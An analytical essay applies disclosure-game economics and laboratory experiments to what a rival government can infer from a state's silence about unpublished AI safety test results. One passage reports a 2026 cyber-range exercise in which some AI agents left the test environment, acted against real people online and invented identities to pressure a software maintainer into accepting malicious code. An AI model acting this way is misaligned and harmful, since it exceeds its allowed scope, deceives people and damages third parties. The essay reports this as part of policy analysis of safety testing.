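# What a state's silence about AI safety tests tells a rival that does not know which tests were run

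## What states report about AI safety tests, and what silence can mean

Suppose a government tests a new AI model before its release and publishes reassuring results on three hazards. The model gives no real help with building a biological or chemical weapon, and it fails to break into a defended computer network. The government publishes nothing on a fourth hazard, whether the model deceives its operators or acts beyond its instructions. A rival government must decide what to conclude. Officials may have withheld a bad result, nobody may have run the test, or the government may have a standing rule against publishing results of that kind, good or bad. All three would leave the same gap in the published record, but a sensible rival would respond differently to each.

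The inference from silence is what a reader concludes about a result from the fact that nobody published it. Economists have studied it since the early 1980s, mostly in cases where sellers know more than buyers about a product or managers know more than investors about a firm. Their best-known finding is that anyone with a decent result will publish it, because readers assume the worst of whoever stays quiet. But this holds only if readers know that the quiet party has a result, and a state often doesn't know whether its rival has results from AI tests.

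### What the tests are, and why a rival can't repeat them

AI safety tests fall into roughly three groups. Some measure dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Others measure resistance to misuse. In these, testers pose as malicious users and try to get past the safeguards that should make the model refuse. The rest examine the model's own conduct, particularly whether it deceives people or takes unauthorized actions.

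In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs such tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior, safeguards and human influence among the areas it had covered in two years of testing. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this work. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Both bodies test models built by private companies.

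In one exercise in July 2026, AISI had AI agents, which are models that work through a task on their own over many steps, try to solve a cyber range, a simulated network in which the agent has to find, say, a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the exercise included 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organizations on the open internet. One agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. AISI had set up a routine hacking test, but it learned about deception and unauthorized action. So even a state's full test inventory, the list of every safety test it has run on a model, published or not, would be an imperfect guide to what the state has learned, and outsiders rarely have that list.

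A rival that wonders about a missing result can't run the test itself before release, because it has no access to the model. After release it can use the public version, but that isn't what the state tested. AISI switches off the developers' filters against misuse, and it notes that the configurations it tested are not commercially available. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, American developers also frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reports that AISI's access depends on voluntary agreements with the major labs. A foreign rival can hardly expect to get one. Models with downloadable weights are the exception, since anyone with enough hardware can examine them.

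A rival also learns little by watching from outside. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues examine how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. They conclude that no state has reliable, detailed knowledge of another's computations, so checking without the other side's cooperation has limited use. A safety test is mostly computation in a data center, with little outside for a satellite to photograph.

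When the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026, it did not disclose the document or the metrics, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that when American institutions certify a model as safe, outsiders have little way to tell whether the developer assessed it alone or with those institutions. Dong also acknowledges Washington's own complaint that a safety pledge without outside verification offers little reassurance.

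### Why silence ought to give a state away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller who knows a product's quality can profit by keeping quiet about it. His example is a monopolist with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and the seller may label it or not, but may not lie. If a box has no label, buyers conclude that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by writing "at least three" on it. If the label reads "at least six", they take it to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. Buyers read every vague label as the worst case it allows, so the seller does best to print the true number.

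This seller is a monopolist. A good seller with competitors has an obvious reason to distinguish itself from the bad ones, but Grossman showed that the argument works even without competitors. A state that holds the only test results on an unreleased model is in roughly the monopolist's position.

The same reasoning applies to those results. Suppose they come in four equally likely grades, from 4 (safest) to 1 (most dangerous), and the testing state wants its model to look as safe as possible. If nobody publishes, the rival knows only that a result exists, so it assumes the average, 2.5. A state with a 4 therefore gains by publishing. (A state with a 3 would also gain a little, which only speeds up the process.) Once the 4s are published, silence can mean only a 3, a 2 or a 1, and the rival's estimate drops to 2. Now a state with a 3 has a clear reason to publish. The average of the remaining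 grades is then 1.5, so a state with a 2 publishes as well, and the rival treats silence as a 1. In this process, called unraveling, states publish every result except the worst, even if no law requires it.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product, a case closer to that of a state with several tests. The salesman may report or conceal each piece but may not misreport it. Milgrom found that the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman holds back is unfavorable, and that the salesman can then do no better than disclose everything relevant. The buyer remains skeptical even in a variant of the model where a full report is impossible because the buyer can take in only some of the data. The salesman reports the best pieces, and a buyer who knows how many pieces there are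 assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported.

### What the argument takes for granted

Unraveling depends on conditions that are easy to overlook in a market for apples. One is that the sender can prove a result. Grossman was thinking of facts like the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check after the sale, and he excluded claims such as that a product will make the buyer happy. A score on a named test is much closer to a weight than "our model is safe" is, but a rival that can't rerun the test can't check the score. That problem is serious but separate from silence, so we assume throughout that whatever a state publishes is true.

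Another condition is that publishing does the state no harm. This is doubtful for AI, where a detailed account of how a model carried out an attack might help the next attacker, so a state can have a legitimate reason to keep quiet. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) model both this kind of harm and doubt about whether the sender has any information. They find that unraveling can still lead to full disclosure when publishing does some harm, especially when extreme outcomes are fairly common.

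Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) point out in *From Design to Disclosure* that the sender must also want to push the reader's beliefs in one known direction. This is less obvious for states than for sellers. A government might want its model to look harmless to a treaty partner and formidable to an enemy. Silence is simplest to analyze when the state wants to look safe, so we start with that case.

The condition that fails most plainly between rival states is that everyone knows the sender has a result. Grossman assumes that buyers "know that the seller knows" how many apples are in the box. Milgrom is more explicit. In his model the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which amounts to knowing N, the number of pieces of data. He suggested studying concealment by making N a random number that the buyer cannot verify, but did not develop the idea there. For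 a state that tests AI, N is the number of tests in its inventory.

### When the silent party may have nothing

The economist Ronald Dye worked out what happens when that condition fails. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), he wanted to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) credits him with a model in which unraveling fails because the sender may have no evidence, and a sender who has some can either disclose it truthfully or pretend to have none.

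*Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) restates the basic mechanism. A buyer who hears nothing can't tell whether the seller received no information or received bad news and withheld it. A seller with bad news can therefore pass as uninformed, and the buyer has to offer both kinds of seller the same price. The uninformed seller can't avoid this, because the model gives him no credible way to show that he knows nothing. Similarly, a government can prove that it has a test result by publishing it, but it has nothing comparable to publish to prove that it never ran a test.

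This doubt changes the result in the four-grade example. If nobody tested the model, the rival has no reason to mark it below the average of 2.5. Silence could mean either an untested model or a bad result, so the rival's estimate has to lie between the two. If the rival thinks it equally likely that the state ran the test and that it didn't, the estimate settles at about 2.2, and a state with a 2 does better to say nothing. States with a 3 or a 4 still publish, so unraveling stops halfway. The state with a 1 gains most, since the rival takes its model for a 2.2. Some of that gain comes from the state that never ran the test, whose model also gets a 2.2 when 2.5 would have been fair.

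Evidence uncertainty is the reader's doubt about whether the silent party has any result to withhold. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, found the same halfway outcome for investors. They also found that if investors learn bad news from another source, managers may disclose information showing that matters are not as bad as feared, which reveals that they had it all along. A government that responded to a leak about its model with a reassuring older test result would likewise reveal that it had been withholding that result.

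Partial unraveling seems to be normal for AI products sold on the open market. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), an experimental study of such markets, notes that suppliers can publicize favorable benchmarks while under-reporting safety risks. Evidence uncertainty makes this kind of selective reporting much safer.

### Three reasons for the same gap

The government that published three results out of four may have seen the fourth and withheld it. If so, that is bad news about the model, because under the assumptions above the government would have published a good result with the others.

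If the government never ran the fourth test, the missing result alone is not evidence about the model, unless officials skipped the test because they had a fair idea of how it would come out.

Under blanket silence, a state withholds all results of a certain kind because of a rule it set before it knew them. The state is then silent whether a model is safe or dangerous, so a rival can learn nothing about the model from the silence. If officials adopt the rule after a run of bad results, they are withholding selectively. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). A rival would want to know which results officials had already seen by then.

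A state can also disclose that a test took place without giving the result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with outside reviews of AI companies, describes a range of public disclosure from nothing at all to detailed, continuing reports. Near the low end, the public learns only that a review took place. The paper treats this as thin information, which is true for judging the model directly. In Dye's terms, however, it is more useful, because a rival that knows a test took place can rule out the innocent explanation for silence that nobody ran one. If the rival can also rule out a blanket rule of secrecy, it can go back to assuming the worst.

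A rival that does not know which AI safety tests a state has run can infer less from the state's silence about them. How much less depends mainly on the testing probability, which is the probability the rival assigns to the state having run a given test. Simple formulas can express this relation.

A state might be able to restore the inference from silence by publishing a test plan before testing begins. The plan would list the tests the state will run, with the date and form in which each result is due. A rival would then have a definite reason for suspicion if a result were still missing after its due date, when it could no longer be assumed that the result was simply not ready. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* gives this idea some theoretical support. It shows that a firm will disclose worse news when investors are more likely to find out whether it has received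 information. But a state that expects trouble can still run a test that is not on the plan, look at the result, and then decide whether to tell anyone.

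## How much silence tells a rival who does not know which tests were run

In the four-grade example, with even odds that the state had run the test, unraveling stopped halfway. The stopping point depends on q, the probability that the state ran the test. Dye's model, which Jung and Kwon extended, gives its exact position.

### Where a tested state goes quiet

In this example, a model's test result lies between 0, the most dangerous, and 1, the safest, and every value is equally likely beforehand. With no news, the rival's estimate is 0.5. The rival knows the probability q that the state has run the test. As before, the state can publish a true result or say nothing, and it can't prove that it has no result.

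A state with a result publishes it if it is higher than the estimate the rival would form from silence. Take q = 0.5, and suppose the rival at first assumes that silence means nobody ran the test. Its estimate after silence would be 0.5, so every state with a result below 0.5 would stay silent. A rival that anticipates this must consider two reasons for silence. With probability 0.5 there was no test, and the model is worth 0.5 on average. With probability 0.25 there was a test and the state hid the result, and those hidden results average 0.25. The weighted estimate is 0.417. States with results between 0.417 and 0.5 now prefer to publish, which lowers the estimate to 0.414, after which it barely changes.

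For the general case, call the cutoff t. A state whose result is exactly t gains nothing either way, so t must equal the rival's estimate after silence:

t = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

The first term on top stands for the untested state, with its average of 1/2. The second stands for the state that ran the test and got a result below t, which happens with probability qt and gives an average of t/2. The bottom line is the total probability of silence. Multiplying out gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution simplifies to

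t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

The cutoff is 0.41 at q = 0.5, 0.24 at q = 0.9 and 0.09 at q = 0.99. At q = 1 it is zero, which is Grossman's complete unraveling. Assuming an even spread of results simplifies the formula, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, proves that any continuous spread has exactly one cutoff, which lies below the average and rises with the probability that the sender has nothing to disclose.

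Because of the square root, even a small doubt about whether the state ran the test raises the cutoff considerably. The rival would have to be 99.99% sure that it had to bring the cutoff down to 0.01. The probability of silence is √(1 − q), and so is the share of silences in which the state did not run the test. At q = 0.9, the state is silent about 32% of the time, and in about two-thirds of those cases it is hiding a result. A rival that was 90% sure of the test before the silence is therefore only 68% sure afterwards, since a state that ran the test would probably have had something to publish.

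The rival may not know what cutoff the state uses. Smith mentions a result by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer that no policy of publishing and withholding could produce a lower estimate after silence than the equilibrium cutoff does. So at q = 0.5, silence never justifies an estimate below 0.41, whatever policy the state follows.

### A missing verdict

Governments often need a verdict more than a score. Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous models and, wrongly, 10% of safe ones. A state publishes a pass and withholds a fail. If its model is dangerous, it stays silent when it ran no test (probability 1 − q) or when the test flagged the model (0.9q), which adds up to 1 − 0.1q. If the model is safe, the same sum gives 1 − 0.9q. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of silence, which is how many times more probable silence is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe:

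likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − 0.1q) / (1 − 0.9q)

A rival updates its belief by converting it to odds and multiplying them by the ratio. A 20% belief that the model is dangerous is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. At q = 0.9 the ratio is 4.8, so the odds rise to 1.2 and the belief rises to 54%.

| Testing probability (q) | Likelihood ratio of silence | Belief in danger, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
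| 1 | 9 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 21% |

If the rival is certain that the state ran the test (q = 1), silence is as strong evidence of danger as a published fail. It is much weaker evidence if the rival is only 90% sure (q = 0.9). A rival that initially sees a 20% chance of danger has to be about 86% sure that the state ran the test before silence raises that chance to 50%.

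A more accurate test would not help the rival much, because the rival still wouldn't know whether there is a result. With a perfect test, which flags every dangerous model and no safe one, the ratio becomes 1/(1 − q). At q = 0.5 that is 2, compared with 1.7 for the imperfect test.

The rival learns less from silence if the state may have a blanket rule against publishing. Smith remarks that Dye's uninformed manager could equally be one who doesn't care about the share price, or who has information but no credible way to convey it. Officials who ran the test under a fixed rule against publishing can be treated the same way. In the formula, q must therefore be the probability that the state ran the test and was free to publish a pass. If the rival is 90% sure that the state ran the test but thinks such a rule is as likely as not to be in force, q is 0.45. The ratio then falls from 4.8 to 1.6,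 and the rival's belief in danger reaches only 29%.

### Ten missing results

A rival will usually see several gaps at once. Suppose the state has published none of ten such tests, and q is 0.5 for each. If the state decided independently whether to run each test, and the tests err independently of one another, the rival can multiply the ratios. Ten factors of about 1.73 multiply to about 236, which raises a 20% belief that the model is dangerous to 98%. The increase is this large because a safe model would have no pass to publish from any of the ten tests only about once in 400 tries, while a dangerous one would have none 60% of the time.

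Suppose instead that the rival thinks there is an even chance that the state has a testing program at all. If it has one, it ran all ten tests, and otherwise it ran none. The ten silences could then all have the same explanation, that there is no program, so the rival can't count them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

Total silence can provide only limited evidence of danger in this case. A state with a safe model is silent whenever it has no program, so with probability at least 1 − q, and a state with a dangerous model is silent with probability at most 1. Total silence is therefore at most 1/(1 − q) times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. Here that limit is 2, so the rival's belief in danger never rises above 33%. Adding or improving tests does not change the limit. Total silence could be as strong evidence as one published fail only if the rival were at least 89%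 sure that the program exists.

This gives a state with a program a strong reason to publish either a good deal or nothing. If it publishes a single pass, the rival learns that the program exists and that the state therefore ran the other nine tests too. The rival counts those nine as fails, because the state would have published any passes. Taken literally, one pass and nine fails multiply the odds of danger by more than 40 million. No real set of tests would give such a figure, because tests of one model tend to go wrong together. Four passes and six fails multiply the odds by 81, which raises the rival's belief in danger to 95%, far above the 33% that follows silence. With five of each, the passes and fails cancel out and the belief stays at 20%, so the state does better to publish. The state therefore hides its program unless at least half the results are good.

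The government in this reference's opening example published three reassuring results but not the expected fourth, so a rival knows that it tests models. The rival therefore has more reason to be suspicious of the missing result than of the silence of a government that has never published anything, even though the second government is more secretive.

Real doubt probably lies between these extremes. Suppose the rival thinks it equally likely that the state skips most tests (q = 0.2) and that it runs most of them (q = 0.8). The average is still 0.5, but ten silences now have a ratio of about 9 instead of 236 or 2, and the rival's belief in danger ends at about 69%. The ten silences are then about as strong evidence as one silence about a test the rival is certain the state ran. For a single test, the rival would need only the average, because the probability of silence is linear in q. For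 several tests, it also needs to know how strongly the state's decisions to run them are correlated.

### Good news at a discount

Dye's reader is suspicious only of silence, because a sender that has published its result has nothing else to hide. In the model in *News Management and the Value of Firms* (Shin, 1994), the reader also has to decide how much credence to give the good news. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, illustrates it with a firm that has six possible values, and the example applies easily to the safeguards on an AI model.

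Suppose safeguards can have any of six strengths, and there are six attacks of increasing force. Safeguards of strength 4 withstand the first four attacks but not the last two. The state has tried each attack with some probability, independently of the others. It follows what Jiang calls the "sanitization strategy", reporting every tried attack that the safeguards withstood and suppressing every one that got through.

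Now the state announces only that its safeguards withstood attack 3. A naive reader, who thinks the state reports whatever it knows, takes strengths 3, 4, 5 and 6 to be equally likely, for an average of 4.5. A skeptical reader reasons that if the strength were 4, the state would have reported surviving attack 4 had it tried that attack. Strength 4 is therefore possible only if the state didn't try attack 4, and strength 5 only if it tried neither attack 4 nor attack 5. If the state had an even chance of trying each attack, the four strengths get weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average drops to 3.7, and the probability that the strength is only 3 rises from 25% to 53%. If the chance of trying each attack is 0.9, that probability is 90%.

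Jiang notes that when all these chances rise, the estimate falls for every possible report. A state known for thorough testing therefore gets less credit than a careless one for the same good result, at least from skeptical readers. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2024) found in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* that some readers partly neglected the sender's selection of what to disclose.

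In Shin's 2003 model, the sender holds a collection of good and bad signals and may show any subset. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* groups it with Dye's model and one by Wolinsky, because unraveling fails in all three for the same reason. The paper adds a case in which the amount of evidence has no upper limit. A hedge fund trades privately for a while before it opens to investors, and its manager may show them the record from any starting date. However long a record he shows, he may be leaving out earlier losses. A government that reports the latest rounds of testing on an AI model leaves the same doubt about the earlier rounds. Yet managers in the paper's hedge fund model sometimes include early losses they could have left out, because a fund with a short history could not have produced so long a record.

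In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart 2025), the sender chooses what to investigate as well as what to show. Money, time and staff limit how many studies it can run, and only the sender knows that limit. In the main example, it runs the same study as often as it can and shows only the best outcome. Suppose the number of studies it can run follows a geometric distribution with a mean of two, and good and bad products are equally common. A good product always passes the study and a bad one passes 20% of the time. A reader who assumes the study was run only once would conclude from a pass that the product has an 83% chance of being good. But averaged over the possible numbers of attempts, a bad product passes at least once a third of the time, so a reader who accounts for repeated attempts puts the chance at 75%.

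A reader that does not know which tests were run still copes quite well, and Arieli and Stewart show that the sender can do as well as if it had bound itself in advance to report everything. Their general result requires that the sender can always run at least one study. The sender then has no innocent reason for showing nothing, so the reader can treat total silence as the worst news. If the sender may have been unable to run any study, the result can fail, though it survives when that probability is small enough. The same failure occurs in the ten-test example. A rival can adjust much more easily for not knowing how many tests a state ran than for not knowing whether it ran any.

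### When q is wrong, or depends on the danger

So far q has been the same for safe and dangerous models. Officials with limited staff may instead test the models that worry them. Write q for a dangerous model and q for a safe one separately, and the ratio becomes

(1 − 0.1 × q if dangerous) / (1 − 0.9 × q if safe)

The top of this fraction can only move between 0.9 and 1, so the ratio depends mostly on the bottom, which is set by how likely the state was to test a safe model. If the state tests 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, the ratio is exactly 1 and silence is no evidence of danger. A published pass is no evidence of safety in that case either, because the good result only offsets the bad sign that officials thought the model needed testing. If officials instead avoid testing models they expect to fail, and so test 10% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, the ratio is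 5.2. The rival is then right to be alarmed by silence, even though the state is probably not hiding a result.

Bertomeu and colleagues offer a single theory for such cases. They treat having no result as an infinite cost of disclosure, whose probability can depend on the true state of affairs. They also add an ordinary cost of publishing to Jung and Kwon's equation. On the scale from 0 to 1, with q = 0.9, a cost of 0.1 raises the cutoff from 0.24 to 0.35. The state then also withholds results between those two values, but the rival's estimate after silence rises only from 0.24 to 0.25.

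A rival can also misjudge q. If q is 0.9 and the rival assumes 0.5, it puts the probability of danger at 30% when it should be 54%. If q is 0.1 and the rival assumes 0.9, it puts the probability at 54% when the silence justifies only 21%. Errors matter most when q is near the top of its range. A rival that knows only that q is between 0.8 and 0.95 can narrow the probability of danger only to between 45% and 61%.

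The rival could in principle estimate q from the state's past behavior. In the model with evenly spread results, a state publishes a share 1 − √(1 − q) of the results that outsiders look for, so if it has published 30% of them, its q is about 0.5. Smith shows that the share also depends only on q when results follow a bell curve, and not on how safe people expect the models to be or how unsure they are. But the estimate assumes that the state follows the cutoff, and real senders follow it less strictly. Bertomeu and colleagues find many negative surprises among the earnings forecasts that firms publish, which the classical models rule out.

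Dye's model assumes the sender knows how the reader will interpret its silence. A government may not know what its rival believes about its test inventory, and several rivals with different beliefs will see whatever it publishes. Suppose it faces a trusting audience with q = 0.1 and a suspicious one with q = 0.99, and cares equally about both. Its best single cutoff is about 0.33. After silence, the trusting audience's estimate is 0.49 and the suspicious one's is 0.18. If the government faced only the suspicious audience, it would publish everything above 0.09, and that audience's estimate after silence would be 0.09. The trusting audience makes it worthwhile to withhold some tolerable results too, so the suspicious audience can't assume quite the worst from silence.

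A state may not always want to look as safe as possible. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017) allow the sender and the reader to share some interests. A sender who shares few interests with the reader hides the worst news, as in Dye, but one who shares most of them discloses extremely bad news and hides moderately bad news. A government that found its own AI model to be a danger to everyone might well want its rival to know. The rival could then read silence as a sign of ordinary problems and nearly rule out catastrophe, but only if it were confident that the other government would see the danger as shared.

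### Can a rival work out how much testing the state did?

So far we have assumed that the rival does not know which tests were run. A serious objection is that the state chooses which tests to run, and a rival that understands the state's incentives may be able to predict that choice. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) models a biased sender who can do research out of the reader's sight and report only the results it likes. In equilibrium, the sender discloses everything it found, even though the reader cannot see what research it did.

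As Herresthal (2022) explains in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, the sender fixes the amount of costly research in advance. It has a reason to do more than it would in public, because a larger pool gives it more results to choose from. The reader can work out how much research the sender would find worthwhile. If that is ten tests and the sender publishes six results, the reader assumes the missing four were bad. The reader no longer doubts how much evidence there is, so unraveling starts again. A sender who honestly ran only six tests would look like one who hid four failures. It therefore has to run all ten and ends up worse off than if the reader had been watching, a loss described in Henry's subtitle as "the cost of proving your honesty."

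*Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion when research is free and the sender secretly chooses what kind to do. In its example, applied here to AI safety, a rival thinks a model has a 25% chance of being safe. The state can publish a certificate only if its private evidence puts that chance at 50% or more. If the rival took the certificate to mean 80%, the state could secretly switch to a weaker test that reached 50% more often, and so collect the certificate more often. The rival allows for this and takes the certificate to mean exactly 50%, and silence to mean that the model is certainly unsafe. Both readings are correct, even though the rival never learns which test the state ran. This result holds if the certificate, even on the most skeptical reading, gets the sender a better response than it would have had with no evidence. Otherwise there is an equilibrium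 in which the sender learns nothing and discloses nothing.

For some AI tests the objection seems right. Smith doubts that Dye's model fits earnings forecasts, because a firm almost certainly knows something about its own earnings. Similarly, if a government has full access to a model that is about to go on sale, and a standard test for help with biological weapons costs it almost nothing, a rival has little reason to doubt that someone ran the test. The rival can set q close to 1 without having seen the test inventory.

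A rival that knows less about the state's circumstances will find it harder to deduce how many tests were run. In Henry's model, the reader can in effect redo the sender's calculation of costs and benefits. To do the same, a foreign government would need to know how many qualified staff the testing body has, whether the developer handed over the model in time, and what the state hoped to gain from each result. States keep much of this secret, and some of it is outside their control, as when a company refuses access. Arieli and Stewart's sender faces such limits, which vary from project to project and which only the sender can observe, so the reader is again unsure how many tests were run. Henry also identifies cases in which the sender does withhold evidence.

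Henry's sender does research to persuade the reader, but governments also test models to decide whether to buy them, to fix them, or to learn what an enemy could do with them. These motives make testing in general more likely, which raises q, but they also make it hard to calculate a definite number of tests. Even a rival that knew ten tests were run would still need to know that the test for deception was among them, and for a newly recognized hazard it may not know that any test exists.

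Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, point to a simpler way to establish how many tests were run. If the reader knows the largest number of extra experiments the sender could have run, the sender can run that many, make them uninformative if it likes, and publish every outcome. This proves that it is hiding nothing, because it had no capacity to run more. It is hard to see a government doing this with AI tests. Much of the work is computation, runs are easy to repeat, and AISI's cyber exercise in July 2026 alone took 122 runs. A rival would have to establish a firm upper limit on the computing time and staff that the state could spare for testing.

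Even if a rival is certain that the state ran a test, silence need not mean the worst result. Herresthal studies a company and a regulator who agree that a clearly unsafe product should be withdrawn but disagree about how safe a product must be. The company tests in private. In its preferred equilibrium, it discloses its findings only when they convince it to withdraw the product. The regulator therefore takes silence to mean that the product met the company's standard, and leaves it on the market if the regulator's own standard isn't too much higher. A government that would never allow the sale of a model it considered catastrophic gives a similar assurance when it allows a release without comment. A rival with much stricter standards would still ask for the results. Herresthal adds that a company unsure of the regulator's standard would rather publish conclusive good news than risk having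 its silence misread. A government unsure of its rival's standard has the same reason to publish its best results.

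## Laboratory experiments on how people read silence

The formulas above describe a rival that reasons correctly from silence. Economists have tested whether people do this by having volunteers, mostly students, play disclosure games for money. No experiment has tested states, but the games can show which mistakes people tend to make when they read silence and what corrects those mistakes.

### When the reader knows there is a result

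*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports the simplest version of the experiment, run at Harvard Business School with 324 people, most of them undergraduates. In each of 45 rounds, a computer drew a number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it only to one player, the sender. The sender could report the number or skip, but could not lie. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, senders earned more when the guess was high, and everyone knew this. Partners changed at random each round, so nobody could build a reputation.

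This experiment has the same structure as Grossman's box of apples. In theory, senders report every number above 1, and receivers infer from a blank screen that the number is 1. Some players kept one role throughout, and others switched roles at random. One of the groups that switched roles also learned the true number after every round.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Switching roles, no feedback | Switching roles, feedback |
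|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |

Unraveling stopped partway, much as it does in Dye's model, even though every receiver knew the sender had a number. This was mainly because receivers who got no feedback guessed about half a point too high after silence, so a sender with a 2 did better by saying nothing. Senders understood this well. In the fixed-role group, they estimated afterwards that receivers had guessed 2.27 on average, when the true figure was 2.24.

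The receivers knew that the testing probability, q, was 1, meaning that every sender had a number, but they guessed as if q were about 0.8. Given how these senders behaved, a receiver who reasoned correctly would have guessed 2.24 only if there had been about a one-in-five chance that the sender had no number.

Carelessness explains some of this, since a player who means to guess 1 can only err by guessing too high. Jin and colleagues used the rounds in which senders had reported the number to estimate how often receivers guessed at random or out of generosity. In the fixed-role group the estimates were about 11% and 3%, too low to account for the guesses after silence. Receivers also underestimated how often senders reported low numbers. They thought that 27% of senders with a 2 had reported it, when 42% had, so they took silence as weaker evidence of a low number than it was. Most individuals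 either read silence nearly correctly or treated it as almost uninformative.

Feedback eventually almost eliminated the error. Receivers who learned the true number each time guessed an average of 2.19 after silence in the first 15 rounds, against a true average of 1.90. In the last 15 they guessed 1.50, against 1.46. Practice without feedback did not reduce the error, which in the fixed-role group was 0.51 in the first 15 rounds and 0.59 in the last 15.

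Other remedies did no better. When the experimenters multiplied the stakes by ten for one more guess, receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings as before. Other players saw how often senders had reported and withheld each number, which was enough to work out the right answer, but their guesses did not improve in the next five rounds. Groups that switched roles withheld low numbers as senders but still overestimated withheld numbers as receivers, so a government that hides its own bad results may be no better at interpreting a rival's silence. Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, found that the error persisted when players could consult others and when the game had a realistic context.

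### A gap beside good results

The government in the opening example published three good results, which ought to make its omission of the fourth look worse. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese 2025) tested whether readers notice this. In the experiment, 120 students at the University of Maryland played 50 rounds without feedback. Half played with one number and half with two independent numbers, of which the sender could report both, either one or neither. In theory, a sender who reports only one of the two numbers must be hiding a 1.

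Senders reported only one of the two numbers in 37% of rounds, usually the higher one. The hidden number averaged 1.83, but receivers guessed about 2.6. This error was larger than in the one-number game, where they guessed 2.25 and the true average was 1.79. Receivers in the two-number game even thought there was a fair chance that the hidden number was higher than the reported one. The screen marked the missing number with the words "No Message", so a visible gap is not enough to make untrained readers suspicious.

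Senders expected receivers to be more skeptical of hidden numbers than they were. They predicted that when one number was reported and the other hidden, receivers would guess an average of 1.75 for the hidden one. They also reported 1s and 2s twice as often as senders in the one-number game (33% against 16.5%). If governments behaved like these students, a state might publish poor results because it expected its rival to notice gaps that the rival would overlook.

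A state that has run many tests can also choose which results to show. Farina and colleagues, in the 2026 version of their study, tested this with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. In the experiment, an urn is red or yellow with equal probability, and its balls carry letters from A to D. A ball from a red urn is an A 45% of the time, and a ball from a yellow urn only 10% of the time. The sender sees the color of the urn and draws 1, 3, 10 or 50 balls, but may show at most one or three of them, depending on the session. The receiver, who knows how many balls the sender drew, states the probability that the urn is red, which the sender wants to be high.

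If the sender drew a single ball and shows an A, the right answer is 82%, which is what receivers said on average. If the sender drew 50 balls, the sender would almost certainly have found an A even in a yellow urn, so showing one proves very little. Receivers lowered their answer to 64%. They understood that the sender had picked the best ball but didn't fully allow for it. For balls of the same quality, receivers made between about two-thirds and four-fifths of the correction that the senders' actual behavior called for.

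Total silence and selective reporting misled receivers to a similar degree. Receivers overestimated the chance of a red urn by 10 to 15 percentage points when the sender could have shown every ball and showed none, and by 5 to 12 points when the sender showed a selection from a larger pool. But senders with 10 or 50 balls showed nothing in only 17 of 2,070 rounds. Receivers knew that these senders had plenty of balls, so showing none would have had no innocent explanation. A state whose rival knows that it runs a large testing program is in the same position, and would probably mislead its rival by choosing which results to publish rather than by staying silent.

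These receivers got feedback after every round, including a full list of the balls the sender had held, but they were still too optimistic in the last 15 rounds. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, feedback closed the gap. Feedback probably helped less here because noisy evidence is harder to learn from. A player who guesses 2 and then sees a 1 knows the guess was too high, but a player who says 64% and then sees a red urn learns almost nothing about whether 64% was right. AI tests are more like the urn, because a government that put the chance of danger at 54% and later found that the model was dangerous would still not know whether 54% had been a sound estimate.

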